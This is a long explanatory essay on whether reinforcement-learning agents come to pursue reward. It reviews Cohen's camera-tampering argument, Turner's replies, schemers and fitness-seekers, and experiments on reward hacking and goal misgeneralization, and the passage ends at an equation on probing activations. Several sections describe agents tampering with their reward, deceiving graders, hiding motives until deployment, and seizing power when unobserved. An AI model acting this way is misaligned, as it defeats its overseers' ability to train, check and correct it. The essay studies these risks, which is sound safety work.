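*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers designers who want an agent to pursue some goal in the world and use reward only to give it information about that goal. Cohen explains the paper's thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and sends it to the agent.

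The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera records, since the two have always matched. It can test which explanation is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, which rules out the box as the explanation, while no observation can rule out the camera. An agent that plans to achieve the goal it has learned from its rewards will keep the card there and stop people from removing it.

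An agent that finds the box hypothesis much more natural may still test the camera hypothesis if it has enough steps left to benefit. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, and trying the card takes effort equivalent to losing 0.01 of reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card raises reward per step from the 0.6 that honest work earns to 1. With 10,000 steps to go, the expected gain from the test is 0.001 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 4, which is 400 times the reward lost to effort. With 10 steps to go, the expected gain is only 0.004, so the agent doesn't run the test. For this reason, the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss include agents that care only about the near future.

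Their argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no large built-in bias towards the goal the designers meant and against the goal of controlling the signal.
- An experiment that separates the two goals costs little according to either.
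- If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably bring it about.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

The last two assumptions extend the argument from an agent putting a card in front of a camera to a conflict that humans lose. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated the probability that each assumption would fail, deliberately erring towards optimism. The estimates included a 40% chance that at least 40% of very advanced agents would violate the assumption about rational learning.

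The thought experiment also assumes that the agent treats reward as evidence about its goal and then plans. A policy network may do neither, and Turner's reply begins with this point.

### Reward as an update signal

In a policy gradient method, reward scales a change to the weights. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" and asking again why a robot that has learned to put trash away would want someone to press the cognition-updater button. The robot may know that pressing the button would make it press the button more in future, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

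This describes the standard loop correctly, but some agents work differently. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods learn which actions to take without learning to predict their results.

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that the restriction leaves out some of the most impressive systems. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning wherever the search stops. The further it searches, the more branches end in real wins and losses, and the less the network's errors matter. Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because a narrow win scores the same as a large one. A program that had learned to value capturing stones wouldn't do that. Turner replied that a search over learned estimates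 need not aim at the reward signal, and would accept calling the system a reward maximiser only if most of its strength came from searching on the signal directly.

Branwen seems to be right about how such programs play. But in AlphaZero's simulator, winning and getting the reward are the same event, so the program never has to choose between them. That choice arises when a planner's model of the world includes the equipment that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues describe planners that score each imagined future with their present reward function. Even with such a model, these planners have no reason to replace the function with an easier one, though they may still have reason to give it false input, for example by holding a card in front of the camera.

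How much the restriction limits Turner's argument depends on what kind of AI people build. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with researchers who expect powerful AI to be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned, than like language models. If they are right, Turner's argument doesn't cover the systems that matter most.

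Model-free training can also produce a policy that seeks reward. In an example of Branwen's, an agent chooses between two arms, and only the left one gives reward. REINFORCE, which has no model of the environment, trains a simple network with no inputs to pick left. If the designers then freeze its weights and move the reward to the right arm, the network keeps picking left forever. In a second case, they use REINFORCE to train a network that has a memory and receives the history of its rewards, while switching the rewarded arm from time to time. With its weights frozen, this network picks the wrong arm perhaps five times after a switch and then changes to the rewarded one.

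Cohen argues that an agent that scores very well across many kinds of task must be able to pursue reward deliberately. For example, to do well in a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each, an agent has to form ideas about what earns points, test them and act on the best. Cohen argues that once an agent has found that this works, it would do the same elsewhere.

Cohen's argument establishes that some training requires the ability to pursue reward, but the step to "elsewhere" is doubtful. The network with a memory follows reward because reward is one of its inputs and changes during the episode. It would keep following that input after training ends, even if the numbers were made up. Language models don't usually receive their reward during an episode, although a coding agent that runs tests and gets failures back receives something close to it. An agent can also work out where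 reward comes from without making it a goal, much as an economist can study what makes people rich without wanting to be rich.

### Which thoughts training strengthens

Turner then argues that the update strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward. When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, the brain makes thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" more likely next time. If "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" was among the thoughts that led there, it gets stronger too, and the person comes to care a little more about reward. But reward doesn't automatically produce thoughts about reward, so a robot that has been attending to cans and bins mostly gets better at attending to them.

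Turner originally argued in the essay that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as not true in general, and the essay now claims only that training upweights certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. The correction matters because the gradient points towards any change in the weights that makes the action more likely, including one that strengthens a circuit that had little to do with choosing it. Turner still thinks, plausibly, that updates can more easily build on what the network already computes.

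Language models caused a larger problem for this step. Turner had argued that reward-seeking would need to take hold early in training, before the agent has learned anything about reward, but abandoned that argument in December 2025. A language model has been trained on text about reward functions and reward-seeking AI before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward are available for training to strengthen. In reasoning models, training can strengthen these thoughts directly, because the written reasoning consists of sampled tokens, just as the answers do. If a model writes "the grader probably checks only the final number" and then scores well, the update makes that sentence more likely.

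Turner gave two further reasons for taking reward optimisation more seriously than in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs seek reward, and may act it out because they regard themselves as smart AIs. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

### What else selection selects for

The selection argument is that training keeps changing the agent in whatever direction brings more reward, so the trained agent should want reward. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, claimed in a talk that trained policies will by default maximise reward outside training as well, and then seemed to soften the claim in discussion.

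Turner answers that the same argument would wrongly imply that people want inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of their genes they pass on, directly or through relatives. Evolution selected our ancestors for this fitness, but it produced people who want friends, food and sex, and who use contraception. So selecting for something doesn't in general produce creatures that want it.

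The evolution analogy works as a counterexample, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what AI training will produce. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas language models have a concept of reward. Evolution also changes genes, which shape a brain that then does its own learning, while a gradient update changes the network that made the decision. Branwen instead argues from the same history that a learned system may well optimise something even if the process that produced it does not, since evolution can't plan but produced people who plan and who want to win at Go.

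A related argument is that people learn from reward but don't spend their lives maximising dopamine. Cohen replies that this would be informative only if all human goals came from reinforcement learning, and that people feel sexual attraction before any experience could have rewarded it. Turner himself guesses in a footnote that most people, given a choice between eating pizza without pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure. That choice would make them reward optimisers if pleasure counted as reward, but Turner doesn't think the two are the same.

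Turner's more direct answer, illustrated by the blue wall, is that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies it. This is hard to rebut when training happens in a single room. It is easier to rebut with a broad curriculum, because neither blue walls nor trash accompany every reward once the tasks include mazes and sonnets. Turner concedes that thinking about reward may then gain strength from every task, while each task-specific drive gains strength only in its own context. He adds that such training selects just as hard for agents that do the rewarded activities, which is true only as long as the grader is accurate.

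*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training in varied environments might favour a general motive. When an agent has no habit for a training environment but knows what would score well there, training strengthens the motive that leads it to use that knowledge. Language models learn general patterns instead of memorising texts for a similar reason. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as a reward model and some test cases, in which case one habit for each could be enough.

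Engineers try many algorithms and keep the ones whose agents score best, so the research field as a whole selects for reward maximisers even if no single training update does. But engineers also look at more than training reward. If a model cheats in an evaluation that they kept out of training, they may change the training and start again. This works against a reward-seeker that cheats openly, but much less well against a model that hides its motives in order to be deployed.

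### Why an agent might leave the button alone

The last step in Turner's argument assumes an agent that already has a goal, such as clearing trash, and can foresee what training will do to it. The agent understands that pressing the reward button would reinforce pressing, and that after enough of this it would stop clearing trash, so by its own standards it shouldn't press. Similarly, Turner argues, people who foresee addiction have reason to avoid cocaine, and parents should keep it away from children too young to understand addiction.

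So the protection works only for an agent that already has goals and foresight. To stop a robot from accidentally getting into the habit of pressing the button, Turner recommends keeping it out of reach until the robot can model the consequences. Developers can't keep a language model away from its grader in the same way, because every training episode ends with a grade. The model also has no button it could leave unpressed to avoid the update.

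The argument counts against wanting reward for its own sake, but it also supports seeking reward as a means to other ends. An agent that wants to keep its goals, and knows that poor scores lead to changes in its weights, has a reason to score well. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse.

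### A prediction that could fail

Turner still expects that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser. In December 2025 Turner set out what would prove this wrong, namely a credible published result about a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets three criteria:

- Given a clear choice, the system takes a higher reward signal without the task, over the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
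- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on demonstrations of it.
- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by editing the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. An unintended way of completing the task doesn't count.

A second prediction is that the behaviour depends on stereotypes about AI in the training text. To refute it, someone would also have to show that the behaviour occurs without them, for example by reproducing it in a model that had never read about AI.

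The third criterion makes Turner's prediction fairly hard to disprove. Suppose a model thinks only about what its grader likes, and produces that without deceiving the grader or tampering with the scoring code. Højmark and colleagues would call it a strong reward-seeker, but it wouldn't count against the prediction. The prediction can therefore come true even if models seek reward in a sense that many people worry about. Finding out whether they do requires tests of what models believe about their graders.

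### Reward as an end, as a means, or as one motive among several

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two types of "training-gamer", a model that aims to do well in training. A terminal training-gamer wants reward on the current episode for its own sake. An instrumental training-gamer, or schemer, seeks reward now to have more power later.

One argument for expecting schemers is that they could have almost any long-term goal, from making paperclips to protecting animals, and still have a reason to score well in training, whereas other models need fairly specific goals to score as well. Carlsmith gives weight to a looser version of this argument, but not to the strict one, because training may favour one type of model however many goals the others could have. However, a model has to earn reward before it knows how to game its training, so its early goals will plausibly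 be close to what the designers reward, and turning it into a schemer would take extra work.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* places these motives on a causal diagram. Passing tests causes reward, reward causes training to strengthen the computation that earned it, and that computation then has influence in the deployed model, which might lead to long-run power. An agent can want any outcome on this chain or something outside it, and training favours a motive to the extent that pursuing it also causes it to be selected.

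For example, an agent might want a high reward number in the log files. If it raises the number by passing tests, training strengthens this motive. If it learns to edit the files without changing the reward used for training, the edit does not strengthen the motive. Whether training strengthens the motive therefore depends on what the agent can do.

Reward-seekers, schemers and well-tuned patchworks of habits can all score about equally well, so other influences must determine which of them training produces. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than many separate habits. Habits are faster than reasoning, and a schemer has to reason further than a reward-seeker does. A schemer that only pursues reward during training may also lose the unused mechanism for stopping that pursuit, and so become a reward-seeker. These influences favour different outcomes,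 and the essay does not quantify them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that reward has no special status among the things a trained agent might want. A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment or a close cause of it. It might want reward on the episode, or the return that follows a single action. These are the same when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is usual with language models, so such training can't distinguish them. An influence-seeker wants its own way of choosing actions to keep shaping the model, even if that means less reward.

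PPO's clipping could conceivably favour influence-seekers, because its cap would make an agent that sacrificed other things for huge returns lose out to one that aimed directly at being selected.

### What each motive predicts once grading stops

Developers could try to tell some of these motives apart with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They credibly offer the model a high reward for something harmful or unproductive, without hiding that they may retrain it afterwards. The predictions below are for idealised cases:

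| What the model wants | In an honest test | When it believes nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on this episode | Takes the reward | Acts as if still in training, or falls back on its other motives |
| Influence in deployment | Declines, to keep its cover | Behaves well enough to stay deployed, and may seize power if it safely can |
| A long-term goal (schemer) | Declines if taking the reward would cost it more power later | Seeks lasting power |
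| A patchwork of narrow things | Depends on the habits | Often behaves much as in training, but some mixtures could be dangerous |
| To do the task as intended | Declines | Carries on with the task |

A test that makes the model an honest offer works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train against the behaviour that such tests reveal, the model may learn to distrust these offers, or training may replace a reward-seeking model with an influence-seeking one that passes the tests.

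The reward-seeker's behaviour without a grader is the hardest to predict. It may condition on being in training, meaning that it acts as if the episode will be graded, however unlikely that is. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of a grade, it ignores the other 99%, because it can't earn reward in those cases. Such an agent would behave after training much as it did during training. Another reward-seeker might care less about reward as a grade became less likely, and its other motives, good or bad, would take over. Training favours conditioning somewhat, since an agent that doesn't condition may slack off and lose reward when it wrongly believes it is outside training. This pressure is weak if, during training, the agent is never as sure that it is deployed as it will be afterwards. Developers can avoid the question by continuing to grade and train the model in deployment.

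Poor grading may cause problems sooner than a lack of grading. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, predicts that fitness-seekers will do well only in ways that someone might check. In AI safety research, where checking is hard, their work could look convincing but be bad. A model that cared about the research itself would try to get the unchecked parts right too, though it might fail for lack of skill.

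All these predictions assume that a model keeps the motives it had at the end of training. The same essay gives reasons to doubt this, partly that "reward" may not refer to anything in deployment, and an agent that notices may start to reflect on what it wants. One copy of a model might arrive at an ambitious goal and pass it to others through shared memory. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that its framework leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of what AIs want.

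## Behavioural tests of game-playing agents

Researchers can test some of these arguments in simple games, where they control both the reward and the layout. They can watch what an agent does in the game it was trained on, then rearrange the layout and watch again.

### Points from a lagoon and a ladder

The reward account predicts behaviour best when an agent exploits a flawed reward in its own training environment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats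 and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

Someone who looked only at the points would have correctly predicted that the boat would circle instead of racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and notes that they changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Designers can avoid this with potential-based shaping, in which the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so a full circle earns nothing.

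Agents exploit learned rewards too. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without using the game score as the reward. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. The agent was trained on the reward model's output. To test the reward models, they then froze some successful ones and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed.

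Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain why an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge failed to complete a level. The agent had to climb a ladder and get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the reward model rewarded places from which success was close. The agent could complete the level only once, but it could collect the reward for standing on the top rung at every step.

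A small error of this kind can make a bad policy score higher than a good one. In a simple example of theirs, with numbers filled in, an agent waits in a lobby for 100 steps on average, passes through a corridor with a reward of −1, reaches a room with a reward of 20, and returns to the lobby. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. If a reward model scores the corridor at +1, a twentieth of the room's reward, standing in the corridor forever earns 1 per step, about five times as much as going round, even though it is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

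Marklund and colleagues attribute such errors to human annotators, who tend to prefer a clip in which success looks near. That can't be the whole explanation for the Atari agents, since in most of those experiments a program judged the clips by the true score. A label on a whole clip also doesn't identify which moment earned the points, so a reward model may credit the moments just before it.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When annotators kept labelling new clips during training, they could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared, and the agent dropped it. So the agents' behaviour followed the reward, whether it was wrong or had been corrected.

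These agents behaved as reward maximisers would, if "reward" means the number the training algorithm received. But nobody moved the targets or the ladder afterwards to see whether the agents would follow them.

### A coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, an arcade game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training, they tested the agent with the coin at a random spot that it could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as capably as before.

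They then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of levels had one, agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and they missed it even less often at higher shares. In those levels, running right sometimes earns nothing, so training no longer rewards it as much as going for the coin.

Small variations don't always have this effect. A mouse trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. The mice kept using location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

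An agent that ignores the coin in *CoinRun* can still get it often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a baseline program that only moved or jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a training method from the researchers' own company, but this comparison doesn't depend on that method.

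Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. In tests, their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. When they varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent later found coins anywhere in the level.

In the changed levels, Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past a reward it had the skill to collect, so it was not behaving as a reward maximiser. This doesn't rule out that it wanted reward but mistook the end of the level for the source of reward, because such an agent would also run past the coin. However, the agent chose each action from the current image alone, with no memory and no record of its rewards. A simple tendency to go right explains what it did without any belief about reward.

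### An actor that ignores its critic

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which uses a critic to help train the policy, or actor. In CoinRun, they tested whether the actor pursues whatever the critic values.

The researchers gave the critic, the part of the agent trained to predict reward, 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of which pixels affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. So the critic had also learned to associate reward with the end of the level rather than with the coin.

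They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had always been. An actor that maximised the critic's estimate would have stopped there, or gone through and come back. The agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

There was never anything beyond the wall in training, so "go right" and "go to the wall" earned the same reward, and the two networks learned different rules even though they share their early layers. The actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore go wrong in new situations even if its critic had learned the true value function. This doesn't apply to systems like the waste-sorting robots, which choose actions by searching for the highest value estimate. A robot of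 that kind with this critic should stop at the wall.

### Yellow gems and spare keys

In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the only path to the gem crossed the red line. Reward maximisation does not predict either choice, because the rewarded object in training always had both the colour and the shape. The agent's preference must come from its network and training algorithm, which evidently made colour easier to learn.

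In Keys and Chests, a key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

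Shah and colleagues found a similar case in which the training data contained enough information to learn the right rule. An agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters hit it, and could pick up protective shields. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, even though only apples had earned it reward in training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough to include time without monsters, did not have this problem.

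### An agent that could see its own reward

None of the agents described so far received its reward as an input, so none could detect during the test that it was earning nothing. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, which nobody had designed to produce a failure, the agent does observe its past reward. It moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with each episode. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for an incorrect one. In training, a bot often accompanies the agent and visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

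Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following it, incurred repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. An agent that pursued reward could have seen the penalties, stopped following and tried another order.

This is better evidence against reward as a goal than CoinRun is, because the agent had the information it needed, but it isn't conclusive. Copying the bot had always worked in training, so the agent may not have learned how to use the reward input. Branwen's imagined two-armed network learned to follow its rewards only because its training kept moving them, whereas the sphere agent apparently never trained with a partner it shouldn't copy. Its developers proposed training it with a wider range of bots so that it would learn which ones to copy.

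### When a path counts as goal-directed

It is easy to say that the mouse "wants" the corner, and harder to say what would make this false. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, based on earlier work by Orseau and others, that compares two explanations of a path. Either the path comes from an "agent", which pursues some reward function R, or it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule that turns what the system observes into an action. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the possibilities:

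p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | R) · prior(R)

p(path | device) = Σ p(path | d) · prior(d)

A policy's goal has misgeneralised if the policy earns low reward in the new environment but its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

The test was run on a 20 by 20 grid to compare two explanations of a path. In the agent explanation, the goal is to reach a particular square. In the device explanation, the path comes from a rule that observes only what kind of cell lies directly ahead. A path leading straight to the goal's former location was roughly eight million times as probable under the agent explanation. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route was about 14 times as probable under the device explanation. The test therefore separates a capable policy with the wrong goal from one that no longer navigates competently.

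But Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths, and did not run the test on the CoinRun or maze agents. They acknowledge that for most problems it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for the goals, and that the sums soon become too large to compute. The result also depends on which goals and devices are included. A result of "agent" means that a goal describes the path more economically than the available rules do, but the network that produced the path may still contain nothing like a goal.

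### Preferences left over from earlier training

Each experiment described so far tested how one or two agents reacted to one change. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities across many agents. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object each. The copies added 96 agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

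The researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes. The 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, made 276 pairs. Training had mostly given the agents no reason to prefer one object to the other, so their choices could have been erratic.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, such that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, as with chess ratings. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit such scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

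Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. The two experiments used different networks and objects, so they do not establish that reinforcement learning favours colour or shape in general.

The agents that had trained on two objects also still placed some value on the first object's features, even when these had played no part in the second stage, in which only the second object earned reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage made the agents value that feature more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Predicting what such an agent will pursue therefore requires knowing its earlier rewards as well as its current one.

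Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, which they call latent policy gradients, describes an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is a weighted sum of the numbers for its features. The method simulates training on these ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights, and raises the value of the rewarded object towards a fixed target. Here is a simplified version in which the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn:

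| Training history | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because it is a cross. The second stage only has to add another 2, which is split between "black" and "cross", and the value of "red" doesn't change. The agent then values the red cross more than the black cross it has just been trained on. In a maze with both, it would choose the red one about 73% of the time.

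The full method also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in the larger data set, which includes agents that trained with distractor objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted these parameters only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so what an agent has trained on seems to matter more than the order of its training.

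The study covers one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. Its method also assumes that an object's value is a sum over its features, which suits objects that differ only in colour and shape. A goal such as "open chests, and collect keys only as needed" may not fit this assumption.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Better training might have given these agents the intended goal, and the effect of randomising 2% of the CoinRun levels supports this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out when ordinary training can fail and how a different training objective might fix it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

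Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of its maze, and the cheese is there in all but 1% of the training mazes. If the return in each maze is between 0 and 1, the mouse loses at most 1 in each of the exceptions, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Real training stops a little short of the optimum. If it can stop 0.01 short, it can produce this mouse's policy, which will fail badly if the cheese is elsewhere in most deployment mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy, but not how likely it is to do so.

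Their alternative uses regret, which is the best possible expected return on a level minus the agent's own. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to make this maximum as small as possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner no longer does well, since the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

They prove that if training comes within ε of the smallest achievable maximum regret, the agent's expected return is within ε of the optimum for any mixture of the levels. In their main setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy plays every level optimally, and the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. An agent within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and hence on any mixture of levels.

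The theorem requires that the adversary can choose from all the levels that matter and that the reward is correct on them. If the reward were wrong in some rare situation, the adversary would presumably pick levels where it occurs and so train the agent to exploit the error, as the boat did.

The experiments used three grid games. In one the cheese is usually in the corner, in another it is usually on a dish, and the third is a version of Keys and Chests. The share of training levels on which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the proxy goal until this share reached about 10% in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish game. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun isn't a general threshold.

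Regret-based training did better in most cases. In the corner game, every version tested produced agents that went to the cheese even when only 1% of training mazes had it outside the corner. The best version worked in all three games even when that proportion was one in 100,000. It used an adversary that edits levels as well as choosing them, and a graph algorithm that calculates the best possible return on each level.

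That calculation is rarely possible outside simple games. Practical versions estimate the best possible return on a level as the highest the agent has ever achieved there, which caused a failure in Keys and Chests. On levels with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, the regret looked small, and the adversary neglected the levels the agent needed. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

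If the intended and proxy goals never required different behaviour on the training levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create levels where they did. Something in the training process has to be able to produce situations that expose the proxy goal, though the designer doesn't have to know that goal in advance.

The reply is therefore partly right. Broader training can make an agent behave as a reward maximiser in many more situations, and regret is a good way to find the situations to train on.

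### Superhuman programs that lose to odd play

A program can also miss out on reward because it lacks skill in some situations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs did not play Go well, but won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided. Training KataGo further against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

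KataGo's losses do not seem to be goal misgeneralisation, even though a system with an excellent record did badly in an unusual situation. Shah and colleagues use the term only if the system could also have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. The CoinRun agent could run and jump well enough to reach most coins, but it used those skills to get to the wall. KataGo lost through blunders, which an agent whose only goal was to win could also make, and there is no sign that it was skilfully pursuing anything else.

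Mistaken beliefs are harder to distinguish from wrong goals in programs that choose moves using a learned value estimate. If such a program overestimates the value of an odd position, it will steer towards that position. This could be described as a mistaken belief about what leads to a win or as a slightly wrong goal. For KataGo, mistaken belief seems the better description, because the errors appear in strange positions that an opponent has engineered and don't fit a consistent alternative goal, such as capturing as many stones as possible. Under either description, the losses are evidence that reward-trained programs can fail to get reward, but hardly any evidence about what they pursue.

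### What behaviour leaves open

Behavioural tests are good at ruling out descriptions of an agent's goal. The test with a permeable wall ruled out "go to the wall" for the CoinRun actor, and the test with an invisible coin ruled out "go to the coin". Such tests can't show that only one description is left, because each test distinguishes only between goals that someone thought to compare. "Go right" and "go away from the start" both fit the actor's behaviour, and nobody has built a level that would distinguish them.

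Behavioural tests also can't show that the network contains a goal, just as they couldn't for the trash robot. Shah and colleagues' definition explicitly doesn't require one. Finding out whether there is one requires examining the network itself, which other researchers have since done for a simulated mouse trained to find cheese.

These games also did not offer the clear choice between the reward and the task that Turner's definition of a reward optimiser requires. No level contained a button that raised the reward directly. The boat came closest to facing such a choice when it gave up the race for points, but it was not abandoning its task, because scoring points was the only task its training had ever set. Only its designers cared about the race.

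The games also give little indication of how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues note that many of their examples were designed to produce failures. Most of these agents had also learned only from their game, so they had no concept of a grader they could have tried to please.

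## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have looked for goals and plans inside the networks of agents that play maze games, the puzzle Sokoban and chess. They found representations of where the cheese was in the maze, of routes for pushing boxes and of future chess moves, and they could often change what the agent did by editing these representations.

### Reading activations and changing them

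When a network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers can train a probe, a simple model that predicts something from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, giving h·p, where h is the list of activations and p the list of weights. If a probe accurately predicts where the cheese is, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form, provided that the probe isn't computing the location itself. Researchers check this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights.

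Information can be present without affecting anything. The mouse's network might register the colour of the walls because its early layers process every colour, while its choice of direction never depends on it. To show that a network uses some piece of information, one has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, do this with the smallest edit that raises a probe's readout to a chosen level α:

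new h = h + p · (α − h·p) / (p·p)

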